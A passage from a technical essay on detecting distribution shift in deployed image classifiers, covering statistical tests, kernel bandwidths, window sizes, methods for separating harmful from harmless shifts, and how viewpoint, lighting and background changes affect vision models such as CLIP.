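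A test can become better at detecting shifts in some directions by becoming worse at detecting them in others. The following table gives the approximate number of inputs needed per sample for 90% power in 3,072 dimensions. The separate tests compare the mean of each coordinate and use the Bonferroni correction. KS tests would need somewhat more inputs.

| Shift | Length of the mean shift | One test on the whole vector | Separate test for each coordinate |
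|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a single coordinate | 1 | 460 | 60 |
| 0.05 in every coordinate | 2.77 | 60 | 1,000 |

Separate tests have more power than a joint test when the shift is concentrated in a few coordinates, and less when many small changes add up. The second row also shows that the loss of power doesn't occur with every shift. A change of lighting alters most pixels, so a larger picture may contain more evidence of it.

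A shorter representation helps only if it preserves the directions in which the inputs have shifted. By the same calculation, a joint test on a representation with 32 coordinates needs only about 60 inputs per sample if the representation keeps the whole mean shift of length 1. A random projection to 32 dimensions keeps on average only 1/96 of the squared length of the shift, so the test then needs nearly 6,000 inputs per sample.

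Shifts that leave the mean unchanged are harder still to detect. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) reports that what an MMD test can detect depends on how fast the total number of inputs $N$ grows compared with the dimension $d$. If $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$, the test detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If it grows more slowly than $d^{3/2}$, the test mainly detects differences in means and covariances. These are growth rates, not exact thresholds, but for 3,072 dimensions $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 and $d^{3/2}$ is about 170,000. On a realistic batch of raw images, a kernel test that can in principle detect any difference between two distributions may therefore do little more than compare means and variances.

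These results assume that the coordinates are not too strongly correlated. Yan and Zhang's conditions, for example, exclude the case in which all pairs share the same positive correlation. Pixels in photographs often vary together, so detection rates for photographs have to be measured in experiments rather than predicted from the figure of 460.

### How many images detection takes in practice

Later work on detection usually starts from an experiment by Rabanser and colleagues. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each dataset, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on the training images, changed the test images in a known way, and checked whether each method detected a shift at the 0.05 significance level. They repeated this on five random splits of the data, with between 10 and 10,000 test images.

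Some of the simulated shifts added random noise to the pixels, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100. Others rotated, moved and enlarged the images, with rotations of up to 10 degrees in the mild version and up to 90 degrees in the severe one. The adversarial shift added small pixel changes computed to mislead the classifier, and the knock-out shift removed images of one class. Two further shifts changed both the images and the proportions of the classes. Most of the shifts had versions that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

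The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that each method detected. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a shorter vector. The untrained autoencoder had random weights.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
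| Raw pixels, KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |

KS tests on the softmax outputs were the best method overall. Replacing the probabilities with the predicted class greatly reduced power, because a network's confidence can change long before its predicted labels do. With ten images, KS tests on raw pixels detected 3% of shifts, which is below the 5% false-alarm rate allowed by $\alpha$.

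Surprisingly, the MMD did worse than separate tests on the same softmax outputs. The scale of the outputs probably explains part of this. Most softmax vectors are close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so two images with different predicted classes are about 1.4 apart. This sets the median distance, and therefore the kernel's bandwidth. A drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 moves a vector by only about 0.05, which barely changes the value of a kernel with such a large bandwidth. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect that small drop if it happens to many images.

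The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. Using the softmax outputs and KS tests, Rabanser and colleagues detected the severe rotations and enlargements in 30% of runs with ten images, 70% with 100 and all runs with 10,000. The mild version required far more data, with detection rates of 0%, 30% and 93% at the same sample sizes. They detected noise with a standard deviation of 1 in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. Each percentage comes from only about 30 runs, so 10% means about three alarms and is hard to distinguish from the false-alarm rate.

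Removing images of one class was also hard to detect (it was detected in 40% of runs with 1,000 images). This is a label shift, so the theory behind testing classifier outputs applies, but it guarantees only that the outputs change, and the change can be small. In a set with ten equally common classes, deleting a tenth of one class lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, and even deleting the whole class gives a total variation distance of only 0.1.

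Shifts were also easier to detect when they affected a larger proportion of the images. With 100 target images, the method detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which examines images one at a time, may be better suited to shifts that affect only a small proportion of images.

An overall rate such as 79% depends on which shifts were tested. If Rabanser and colleagues had included more kinds of faint noise, every number in the table would be lower. The ranking of the methods is more informative, though it comes from two easy datasets and one small network.

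Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested shift detection on ImageNet with larger networks. They report that KS tests on softmax outputs are also very effective there, and more so with a 50-layer ResNet than with an 18-layer one. They criticize the amount of computation required, because a two-sample test processes the source sample again for every new batch.

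Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector processes the source sample once. It chooses several confidence thresholds and records the coverage at each, which is the share of source images on which the network's confidence reaches the threshold. From these shares it computes limits that the coverage is very unlikely to cross while the distribution stays the same. To check a new batch, the engineers only need to count how many images reach each threshold and see whether the coverage crosses a limit. They report that the detector identifies shifts as well as or better than the two-sample tests, with a computation time five orders of magnitude lower. Because the detector uses only confidence, it misses odd views on which the network is as confident as on ordinary photographs.

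Features from a general-purpose vision model avoid this dependence on one classifier's confidence. A common choice is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses CLIP features to rank image datasets by their distance from a classifier's training data. Three CLIP networks of different sizes gave similar rankings under two distribution distances, one of them a kernel distance related to the MMD, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. Rankings under another distance, based on matching images to class names, were unstable across the three networks. This suggests that CLIP features can identify large shifts fairly consistently, but because the study ranked whole datasets, it doesn't show how few images a test on these features would need.

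### Choosing the kernel bandwidth

The power of an MMD test also depends on the kernel's bandwidth. The usual choice is the median distance, which Reddi and colleagues describe as a heuristic without a theory of when it works. In their simulations with normal distributions and a Gaussian kernel, the median distance gave the highest power of the bandwidths they tried. With heavier-tailed Laplace distributions and a matching kernel, much larger bandwidths did better.

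For mean shifts, Ramdas and colleagues found that the exact bandwidth hardly matters as long as it isn't too small. Their proof covers bandwidths well above the median distance, and their simulations support the same conclusion at the median.

A shift can also be local, affecting a few inputs in a small region of the representation. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes setting the bandwidth to the size of that region. Kaleche tested this on text embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from text. The test replaced a small share of the points in windows of 200 embeddings with a tight cluster of known radius, then searched for the bandwidth that best separated changed from unchanged windows. Over 26 searches, the median ratio of best bandwidth to cluster radius was 1.12, and half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52.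 Some were as high as 4, because the power to detect the change often had a second peak at a bandwidth near the median distance between points in the whole sample.

In another experiment, Kaleche reduced the diversity of the embeddings in a window and then restored their original mean and covariance. Kaleche measured detection by AUC, the probability that a changed window scores higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance). The MMD test had an AUC of 0.60 with the median bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less.

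These findings are compatible with those of Ramdas and colleagues, which concern a different kind of change. A mean shift moves every input and is visible at the scale of the whole sample, whereas the changes in Kaleche's experiments are visible only at short distances. Detecting them therefore also requires that some inputs be close together. Kaleche first reduced the embeddings to about nine dimensions. With 3,072 independent coordinates of variance 1, nearly all pairs of inputs would be between 75 and 82 apart, so a small bandwidth would treat every pair as equally dissimilar.

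Kaleche supports the rule with a theorem about polynomial tests, which compare the averages of polynomials in the coordinates, such as means, variances and higher moments. To detect a feature of radius $\varepsilon$ that contains a share $f$ of the data, such a test needs polynomials of degree at least

$$\frac{\log(1/f)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If the data is scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and 5% of it is in a region of radius 0.1, a polynomial test must have degree at least 15. The bound applies only to polynomial tests, so it doesn't limit an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel. The case for matching the kernel's bandwidth to the region's radius is based mainly on the experiments. These all used text, so the ratio of 1.12 may not hold for image features.

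Applying the rule also requires knowing the size of a change before detecting it. Kaleche estimated the size from changed and unchanged windows, overestimated it by a factor of 1.6 to 3, and halved the estimate to compensate. An engineer waiting for an unknown shift has no changed windows to estimate it from. Testing several bandwidths and correcting for the number of tests is more practical, and Kaleche notes that this is standard and takes little compute.

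### Window size and delay

A deployed classifier receives a stream of images, which engineers cut into windows and test one after another. Larger windows give each test more power but take longer to fill. The earlier example, a mean shift of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, shows the trade-off. Suppose the shift begins at the start of a window, and engineers test each window at the 0.05 level against a fresh source sample of the same size.

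| Window size | Power per window | Average inputs until an alarm | Average inputs between false alarms without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 620 | 2,000 |
| 350 | 71% | 490 | 7,000 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The smallest window causes the most false alarms here, and it is not the fastest to raise an alarm because the test misses the shift in most windows at that size. Smaller windows would work better for a severe shift. In practice, the shift usually begins partway through a window, and the mixture of old and new images makes it harder to detect.

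Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detection on windows of only 16, 32 and 64 images, with drones in mind. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others, using only the classes the collections share. The accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. To detect this shift, they ran the tests from two open-source monitoring libraries on the features just before the network's last layer.

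Detection generally improved with window size, but the tests differed widely. The Cramér-von Mises test, which is similar to the KS test but adds up the squared gaps instead of taking the largest, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. A window that small can therefore be enough to detect a shift between two real photo collections. A test based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ, detected little in small windows. However, these rates count only alarms on shifted windows, so a test that raises alarms too easily would also score well.

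For comparison, Almansour and Tonguz scored images one at a time with six methods for detecting unusual inputs. These methods need no window and take 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image. On the same shift, their AUC for single images was only 0.71 to 0.77. At a threshold that flagged 95% of the shifted images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. Most shifted aerial photographs look normal on their own, and the change becomes clear only across many of them.

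The time to an alarm includes the time it takes to fill the window and the time it takes to run the computation. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the computation time, since the filling time depends on the camera. At one picture per second, a window of 64 pictures takes about a minute to fill, which is too long for avoiding an obstacle but fine for noticing that a drone has reached unfamiliar terrain.

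Engineers compare detectors fairly on a stream by fixing the average time between false alarms and then measuring how long each detector takes to flag a change. Kaleche did this with 25 streams of text embeddings, allowing an average of one false alarm per 100 windows. In every stream, an MMD test with a quarter of the median bandwidth raised an alarm in the first window after the change, as did two statistics that need much less computation. However, Kaleche set the alarm thresholds on only 120 unchanged windows, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above or below one in 100.

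All these calculations assume that the images in a window are independent draws, but neighbouring video frames are correlated. A drone hovering over a field may take 64 nearly identical pictures. A permutation test would treat them as 64 independent observations and report a shift, even if fields are just as common in the source data. Rabanser and colleagues describe this correlation over time as an open problem for detecting shift in streams. Engineers can reduce it by sampling images further apart in time, but the window then takes longer to fill.

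## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A shift is harmful only if it lowers a classifier's performance by more than a stated tolerance. An alarm from a two-sample test means only that the inputs have changed, which alone is no reason to retrain the classifier or take it out of use.

Rabanser and colleagues found a clear example of a harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. Their source images came from angles between 0° and 175°, and their target images from angles between 180° and 355°. The tests detected this shift, and found none when the researchers shuffled all the angles between the two sets. Yet the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones. The doormat example at the start shows that a change of viewpoint can also cause serious errors, so this result applies to these objects and this classifier, not to viewpoint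 changes in general.

The tests also detected a shift between the training and test images in MNIST's own split, which looks random. Many of the images that indicated the shift were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The difference is hard to see, and Rabanser and colleagues' check for harm classified it as harmless.

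A short formula explains such cases. Suppose every input has one correct label, and let $M$ be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In a covariate shift the correct labels stay the same, so $M$ does too, and the error rate changes by

$$q(M) - p(M)$$

where $p$ is the source distribution and $q$ the target distribution. If $M$ has probability 0.05 under both, the error rate stays at 5% even if all the other inputs look completely different. A two-sample test responds to changes anywhere, including the inputs that the classifier handles well. Nguyen and colleagues, who tested shift detectors on 14 datasets for *When to Trust a PFN*, include one shift that raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. KS tests on the softmax outputs and an MMD test raised an alarm on practically every batch of it.

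### Harm that leaves the inputs unchanged

A test that uses only inputs cannot detect a concept shift, however many inputs the engineers collect, because the two input distributions are identical.

Nguyen and colleagues showed this on ten datasets with TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled examples and some new rows, it predicts the new labels without further training. For image datasets, the rows hold features from a pretrained vision network. The researchers applied a fixed permutation to the class labels of each test batch and left the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten datasets, the AUC of their shift detector stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because their method of sampling the classes had also changed the inputs slightly.

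They also changed the proportions of the classes and kept the images within each class the same. This barely affected accuracy, but the detector reached an AUC of at least 0.92 on seven datasets. It hardly responded when every label was permuted, which was disastrous. That is an extreme intervention, but a milder concept shift, such as a hospital's new threshold for a suspicious nodule, is just as invisible to the detector if the scans stay the same.

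A visible shift can have several causes with different effects. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may drop because customers are losing interest, or because a database error has replaced some activity counts with zeros. The inputs look alike in both cases, but only the loss of interest makes cancellations more likely.

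Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1-score, a performance measure between 0 and 1, without new labels. A method that reweights old labelled data was off by 0.01 when customers had really become less active and by 0.16 after the database error. Assuming unchanged performance would have been off by only 0.09 after the database error. A method that assumes the labels stay the same while the recorded features change was off by 0.41 when customers had really become less active and by 0.05 after the database error. Engineers therefore need to know the cause of a shift, or collect some labels, before they trust such an estimate.

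### Labelling the most target-like images

Rabanser and colleagues judge harm with a small number of labels. They train a domain classifier, pick the images it most confidently assigns to the target data, and ask someone to label them. If the deployed model is much less accurate on these images than on source data, they treat the shift as harmful. In their experiments, this took roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample.

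The method needs someone to supply correct labels, and it has no guarantee against flagging a harmless shift as harmful. The selected images are also not representative of the target. Suppose a model is right on 95% of ordinary images and 50% of rotated ones, and a tenth of the target images are rotated. Its accuracy on the target is 90.5%, but the domain classifier will mostly select rotated images, on which accuracy is 50%. The selected images are useful for finding out what has gone wrong, but engineers would do better to label a random sample to estimate overall accuracy. With 100 random images, the standard error in this example is about 3 percentage points.

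### Training models to disagree

Without any target labels, engineers can still ask whether the training data determine how the new inputs should be labelled. Suppose the training photographs show doormats only from familiar angles. A second network could learn to label those photographs correctly and still mislabel a doormat seen from an unusual angle. If the training data had determined the label for the unusual view, the second network could give it a different label from the first network's only by making mistakes on the familiar views.

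Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains a new model $g$ of the same type as the deployed classifier $f$, using the labelled training set $P$ and an unlabelled target batch $Q$. With $K$ classes, the new model minimises

$$\frac{1}{|P|+|Q|}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in P} -\log g_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\in Q} \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)} -\log g_c(x)\right]$$

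where $g_c(x)$ is the probability that $g$ gives to class $c$. The first sum is the usual penalty for a low probability on the true label. The second is small when $g$ spreads its probability over the classes that $f$ did not predict. With three classes, it is 2.30 per image if $g$ gives 0.8 to the class that $f$ predicted and 0.1 to each of the others, and 0.92 if $g$ gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

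The weight $\lambda$ is $1/(|Q|+1)$. If a correct label on a training image counts as one point and a disagreement on a target image as $\lambda$ points, ten disagreements on a batch of ten are worth 10/11 of a point, less than one correct training label, so agreement with the training data takes priority. Detectron then trains further models on the target images on which no earlier model disagreed with $f$, and records the share of the batch on which at least one model disagrees with $f$. It repeats the procedure with unseen source images and raises an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the target images.

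Ginsberg and colleagues assume a covariate shift and prove that enough extra disagreement implies one. If there is no shift, and a model is tested on ten unseen images from each distribution, the probability that it disagrees more often on the target images is at most 41%. This bound is below one half because ties are possible. A higher probability proves that the inputs have shifted, but not that accuracy has dropped. The theorem also requires target images that the disagreeing models have not seen in training. Detectron trains on the whole batch, because splitting ten images would leave too few, so the theorem does not cover the test as engineers would run it.

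Detectron needs the original training data and a new round of training for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a monitor called D3M. Its classifier has a last layer that gives a probability distribution over the logits of each image instead of a single logit vector. D3M works as follows:

1. Draw many sets of logits for a batch and turn each set into predicted labels.
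2. Compute how often each set of labels disagrees with the classifier's usual predictions, and keep the highest disagreement rate.
3. Before deployment, do this for many batches of held-out source images to learn which rates are normal.
4. In use, raise an alarm if a batch's rate is at or above the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the normal rates.

The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that D3M, Detectron and two tests of the inputs detected at $\alpha$ = 0.10, according to Nguyen, Shui and colleagues. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals. Both shifts are known to reduce accuracy.

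| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 20 images | 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 7 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 38 | 87 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 62 | 69 |
| Detectron | 37 | 54 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| D3M | 40 | 45 | 74 | 89 | 93 | 99 |

The disagreement methods are far better on small batches of images. On CIFAR-10.1, the KS tests detected the shift no more often than their false-alarm rate. The advantage is less clear on tabular data from heart-disease patients, where a domain classifier detected 98% of batches of 50, compared with 82% for Detectron and 69% for D3M. D3M's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

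The table covers only harmful shifts. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also report a harmless one. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on later records, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

### What disagreement proves about harm

The theory of D3M covers an idealised version of the method with two classes. It assumes that the same rule gives the correct labels on source and target, and that this rule is among the models the method can choose from. Under these assumptions, a harmful shift always makes extra disagreement possible, because the correct rule disagrees with the classifier wherever the classifier is wrong.

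Disagreement doesn't imply harm, since the classifier may be right about an image whose label the training data don't determine. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which disagreement would imply harm. The disagreement rate has to rise from source to target by at least $2(\kappa + \varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed on the source. But by the definition of total variation, the rate can rise by at most $\kappa$, so no real shift can meet the condition. The claim that D3M responds to harm therefore rests on its experiments.

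D3M's false-alarm guarantee has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover every shift that leaves accuracy intact. With enough data, the false-alarm rate stays close to $\alpha$ or lower, but only for shifts on which no suitable model disagrees more than it does on the source data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector, CALD, on 14 datasets, seven with harmful shifts and seven with harmless ones. CALD briefly retrains the last part of a tabular network to disagree on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled source set. It raises an alarm if the loss on the source set ends up unusually low, which means that disagreement was easy. With the better of two networks, CALD detected at least 99% of the batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh. But on two harmless shifts, in bank-marketing and diabetes data, it raised false alarms on at least 92% of the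 batches with either network.

Those false alarms do not contradict CALD's guarantee, which covers only batches with no shift. With 50 source batches for comparison and $\alpha$ = 0.05, it limits the false alarm rate on such batches to 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. The guarantee also requires engineers to fix the settings in advance, whereas the detection rates above come from learning rates chosen using known shifted data. The researchers set the line between harmful and harmless at a drop of about 4.8 percentage points, based on their sample sizes, but a hospital might well object to a smaller drop, such as 4.5 points.

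### Tracking the error rate with a few labels

If correct labels arrive for even a small random share of the inputs, engineers can monitor the error rate directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that does this with labelled data alone. The risk is the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The monitor computes an upper limit $U_0$ on the source risk and, at each time step $t$, a lower limit $L_t$ on the average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when

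$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the engineers are willing to accept.

The lower limits hold simultaneously at all time steps with a chosen probability. Engineers can therefore check after every label while keeping the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level $\delta$. The guarantee needs independent labelled examples but no assumption about how the distribution changes, so it also covers concept shifts.

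A monitor that averages risk over all steps since deployment is slow to detect a rise after a long period of low risk. If the risk is 0.05 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 0.25, the average takes another 334 steps to exceed 0.10, even if the engineers know every risk exactly.

Zhang and colleagues speed up detection by also using unlabelled inputs, with labels predicted by the deployed model or another one. Suppose the deployed classifier's error rate on the unlabelled inputs is 12% when measured against the predicted labels. On the labelled inputs, its error rate is 10% against the predicted labels and 15% against the true ones. The predicted labels understate the error by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 17%. This estimate is right on average however bad the predicted labels are, but poor labels make it noisier, so the method relies on them less. The bound on false alarms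 stays the same.

A test on CIFAR-10 images gradually increased the noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method, which adds predicted labels, raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the method that uses true labels alone. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The predicted labels cut the delay from about 200 steps to 160, a modest gain. The experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter level would delay every alarm.

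### Harm to calibration

All these methods define harm mainly by the number of wrong labels. A shift can damage calibration without changing accuracy, or reduce accuracy without damaging calibration. In this invented example, a classifier with two classes gives the same confidence to every image:

| Situation | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |
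| Confidence rises, accuracy holds | 90% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Both fall together | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |

An error-rate monitor would raise an alarm on the third row but not the second, although only the second has a calibration problem. Monitoring the Brier score instead hardly helps, because it also responds much more strongly to the loss of accuracy than to the calibration problem. When Zhang and colleagues monitored half the Brier score in another run of their noise experiment, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 using labels alone. An alarm based on the Brier score does not by itself mean that the classifier has become miscalibrated.

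Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce CALD's false alarms by raising an alarm only if the network's confidence also dropped. On average, this raised the share of harmless batches without an alarm from 50% to 83%, and lowered detection of harmful shifts only from 80% to 77%. It didn't help with their bank-marketing data, where confidence fell sharply but accuracy fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so the network presumably became underconfident. More dangerously, as they acknowledge, the rule would suppress true alarms if the network were overconfident.

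With some labels, engineers could apply the sequential method to calibration. For each labelled image, they would subtract 1 from the confidence if the prediction is right, leave it unchanged if the prediction is wrong, and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. The average of these values rises when the classifier becomes overconfident overall, so the same limits and false-alarm guarantee apply. In the second row of the table, the average before rescaling rises from 0 to 0.07. Overconfidence and underconfidence would still cancel, as they do in a wide ECE bin, so detecting both requires separate averages for different ranges of confidence, which takes more labels.

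## What changes of viewpoint, lighting and background do to a vision model

Many of the shifts in the experiments so far were artificial, such as added noise or permuted labels. In ordinary use, a vision model receives images of objects from new angles, under new lighting and against new backgrounds. These are mostly covariate shifts, because they rarely change the correct label (a doormat at night is still a doormat). They can still greatly harm the model's performance, and the amount of harm differs widely between the three.

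### How each change alters the picture

A camera's pose consists of six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Turning a camera on the spot moves everything in the picture but reveals new surfaces only at the edges. Moving the camera does more, because near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones. In a simple camera model, a sideways move of length $t$ shifts a point at distance $Z$ by

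$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,t}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f$ = 200 and a move of 10 cm, a mug 1 m away shifts by 20 pixels and the wall 4 m away by 5. The mug therefore uncovers a strip of wall 15 pixels wide on one side and hides an equal strip on the other. The first picture contains no information about the uncovered strip, so nobody can compute the second picture from the first without guessing. A longer move around the mug may also hide its handle, which is the part that distinguishes it from a glass.

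A change of lighting alters how bright surfaces look without moving them. The brightness of a matte surface is proportional to the lamp's intensity, the share of light the surface reflects, and the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. Moving a lamp from straight in front of a surface to 60° to the side, at the same distance, halves the brightness. A coloured lamp scales the red, green and blue values by different amounts. Lamps also cast shadows and create highlights on shiny surfaces. The position of a highlight depends on both the lamp and the camera.

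Light from several lamps simply adds up. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OLATverse*, make use of this in a collection of photographs of 765 real objects, taken by 35 cameras under 331 separate lamps. If $I_j$ is the picture with only lamp $j$ on, the picture with all the lamps at brightnesses $w_j$ is

$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{331} w_j I_j$$

So for one object and one camera, 331 numbers determine millions of pixel values. The sum holds for the light that reaches the sensor. It is only approximate for stored photographs, because an ordinary camera compresses the bright values and cuts off the brightest.

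A new background changes the pixels around an object but may leave the object's own pixels unchanged. It does harm by breaking associations learned in training. If nearly all the doormats in the training set lie in front of a door, a network can use the door as evidence of a doormat, and it loses that evidence when the doormat lies on a kitchen floor. A new room usually brings new lighting too.

Viewpoint and lighting can be described with a few numbers: six for the camera's position and orientation, and a handful more for a lamp's position, colour and brightness. Changing one of these numbers can alter most of the image. Background is harder to describe this compactly because, even if an engineer treats it as a single choice, the number of possible rooms is enormous.

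### Why the path through pixel space is curved

As a camera moves steadily, its pictures trace a path through pixel space that is usually far from straight. Suppose a white dot, one pixel wide, moves along a row of ten black pixels. Any two of the ten pictures differ in two pixels, so they are 1.41 apart, whether the dot has moved one place or nine. The path from the first picture to the last is 9 × 1.41 = 12.7 long, but the straight line between them is only 1.41 long. The picture halfway along that line has a grey dot at each end of the row, and the camera never takes it.

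When the edges of objects, shadows or highlights move, the image traces a curved path through pixel space, as it does when the dot moves. Dimming a lamp traces a straight line because it lowers all the pixel values in proportion, at least before the camera compresses them. Fading one background into another also traces a straight line.

A change of viewpoint moves different images in different directions in pixel space, whereas the mean shifts in the earlier calculations, such as adding 0.05 to every coordinate, moved every input in the same direction. The pixel changes that turn a front view of one mug into a side view will not do the same for a mug elsewhere in the picture, or even for the same mug once it has turned a little further.

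### ObjectNet

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) presented a test set that deliberately varies viewpoint and background. Collections such as ImageNet often show objects on typical backgrounds and from a few usual angles, and a network can score well on them by relying on these patterns. Barbu and colleagues instead paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and where to take the picture from.

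ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning any network on its pictures. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that anyone can check whether the picture has ended up in a training set. Users remove the border just before testing. These precautions matter because there would be no shift when testing a network that had trained on these photographs.

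On the shared classes, ImageNet networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet itself. Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5 (2018). The newer ones did better on both test sets, but the gap stayed large. These figures are too old to indicate how accurate current models are.

Part of the drop had another cause. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that many of the photographs show several objects, while the networks had learned mostly from pictures of a single object. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and tested six networks on the contents of the boxes. With his code, accuracy was about 20 to 30 percentage points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

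Borji's results on whole photographs were lower than the original ones, probably because he prepared the pictures differently. Measured against the original results, using the boxes therefore recovered only about 10 to 15 points of the drop. Borji calculates that adding 30 points to the best original result would still leave a gap of at least 15 points.

It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from viewpoint. Cropping to a box removes other objects and most of the background and makes the object larger, so the gain from the boxes combines three effects. Unusual angles contribute to the remaining gap, but Borji also found wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and dim photographs. ObjectNet varied rotation, viewpoint and background together and did not control lighting. Overall accuracy on ObjectNet therefore shows that ordinary changes can greatly reduce a model's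 performance, but it can't be used to rank those changes by their effect.

### Changing only the viewpoint

Computer graphics can rotate an object without changing anything else in the picture, as Alcorn and colleagues did with their fire truck. A later study used a large public library of 3D models in about 1,200 categories. It tested several versions of CLIP, the network trained on captioned pictures, on images of each object in 12 random orientations against a plain background. The largest version, trained on about two billion picture-caption pairs, identified the object correctly in 32.3% of the images. It identified 50.1% of the objects correctly in at least one of their 12 images.

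The 18-point gap between these numbers is an imperfect measure of the harm from rotation, because the second number also counts lucky guesses. Their ratio is more useful. The network failed on half of the objects from all 12 directions, so rotation was probably not the main problem for those. On the other half, it was right on 64% of the pictures, so it failed from about one direction in three even on objects it could recognise. For a smaller version of CLIP, training on five times as many pairs raised the accuracy on random rotations only slightly, from 30.6% to 32.9%. These networks are also several years old.

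Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, examined which views cause trouble. They took nine widely used vision networks, including CLIP, and measured how quickly the features change as the camera moves. The instability of a view $v$ is the average distance between its features and those of the neighbouring views:

$$\text{ins}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

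Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbouring views, $f$ gives the network's features for a view, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors. Michalkiewicz and colleagues call the top 3% of views unstable and divide them into two kinds. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object so that its shape disappears, as when a painting appears edge-on. The others are merely rare in the training data. For example, the network can mistake a mattress seen from the front for a closed laptop, because the training data contain far more laptops than mattresses from that angle.

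The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent. The catalogue objects are computer renderings with overlapping categories, so CLIP is scored as correct if the true category is among its top five guesses. For the real photographs, only its top guess counts.

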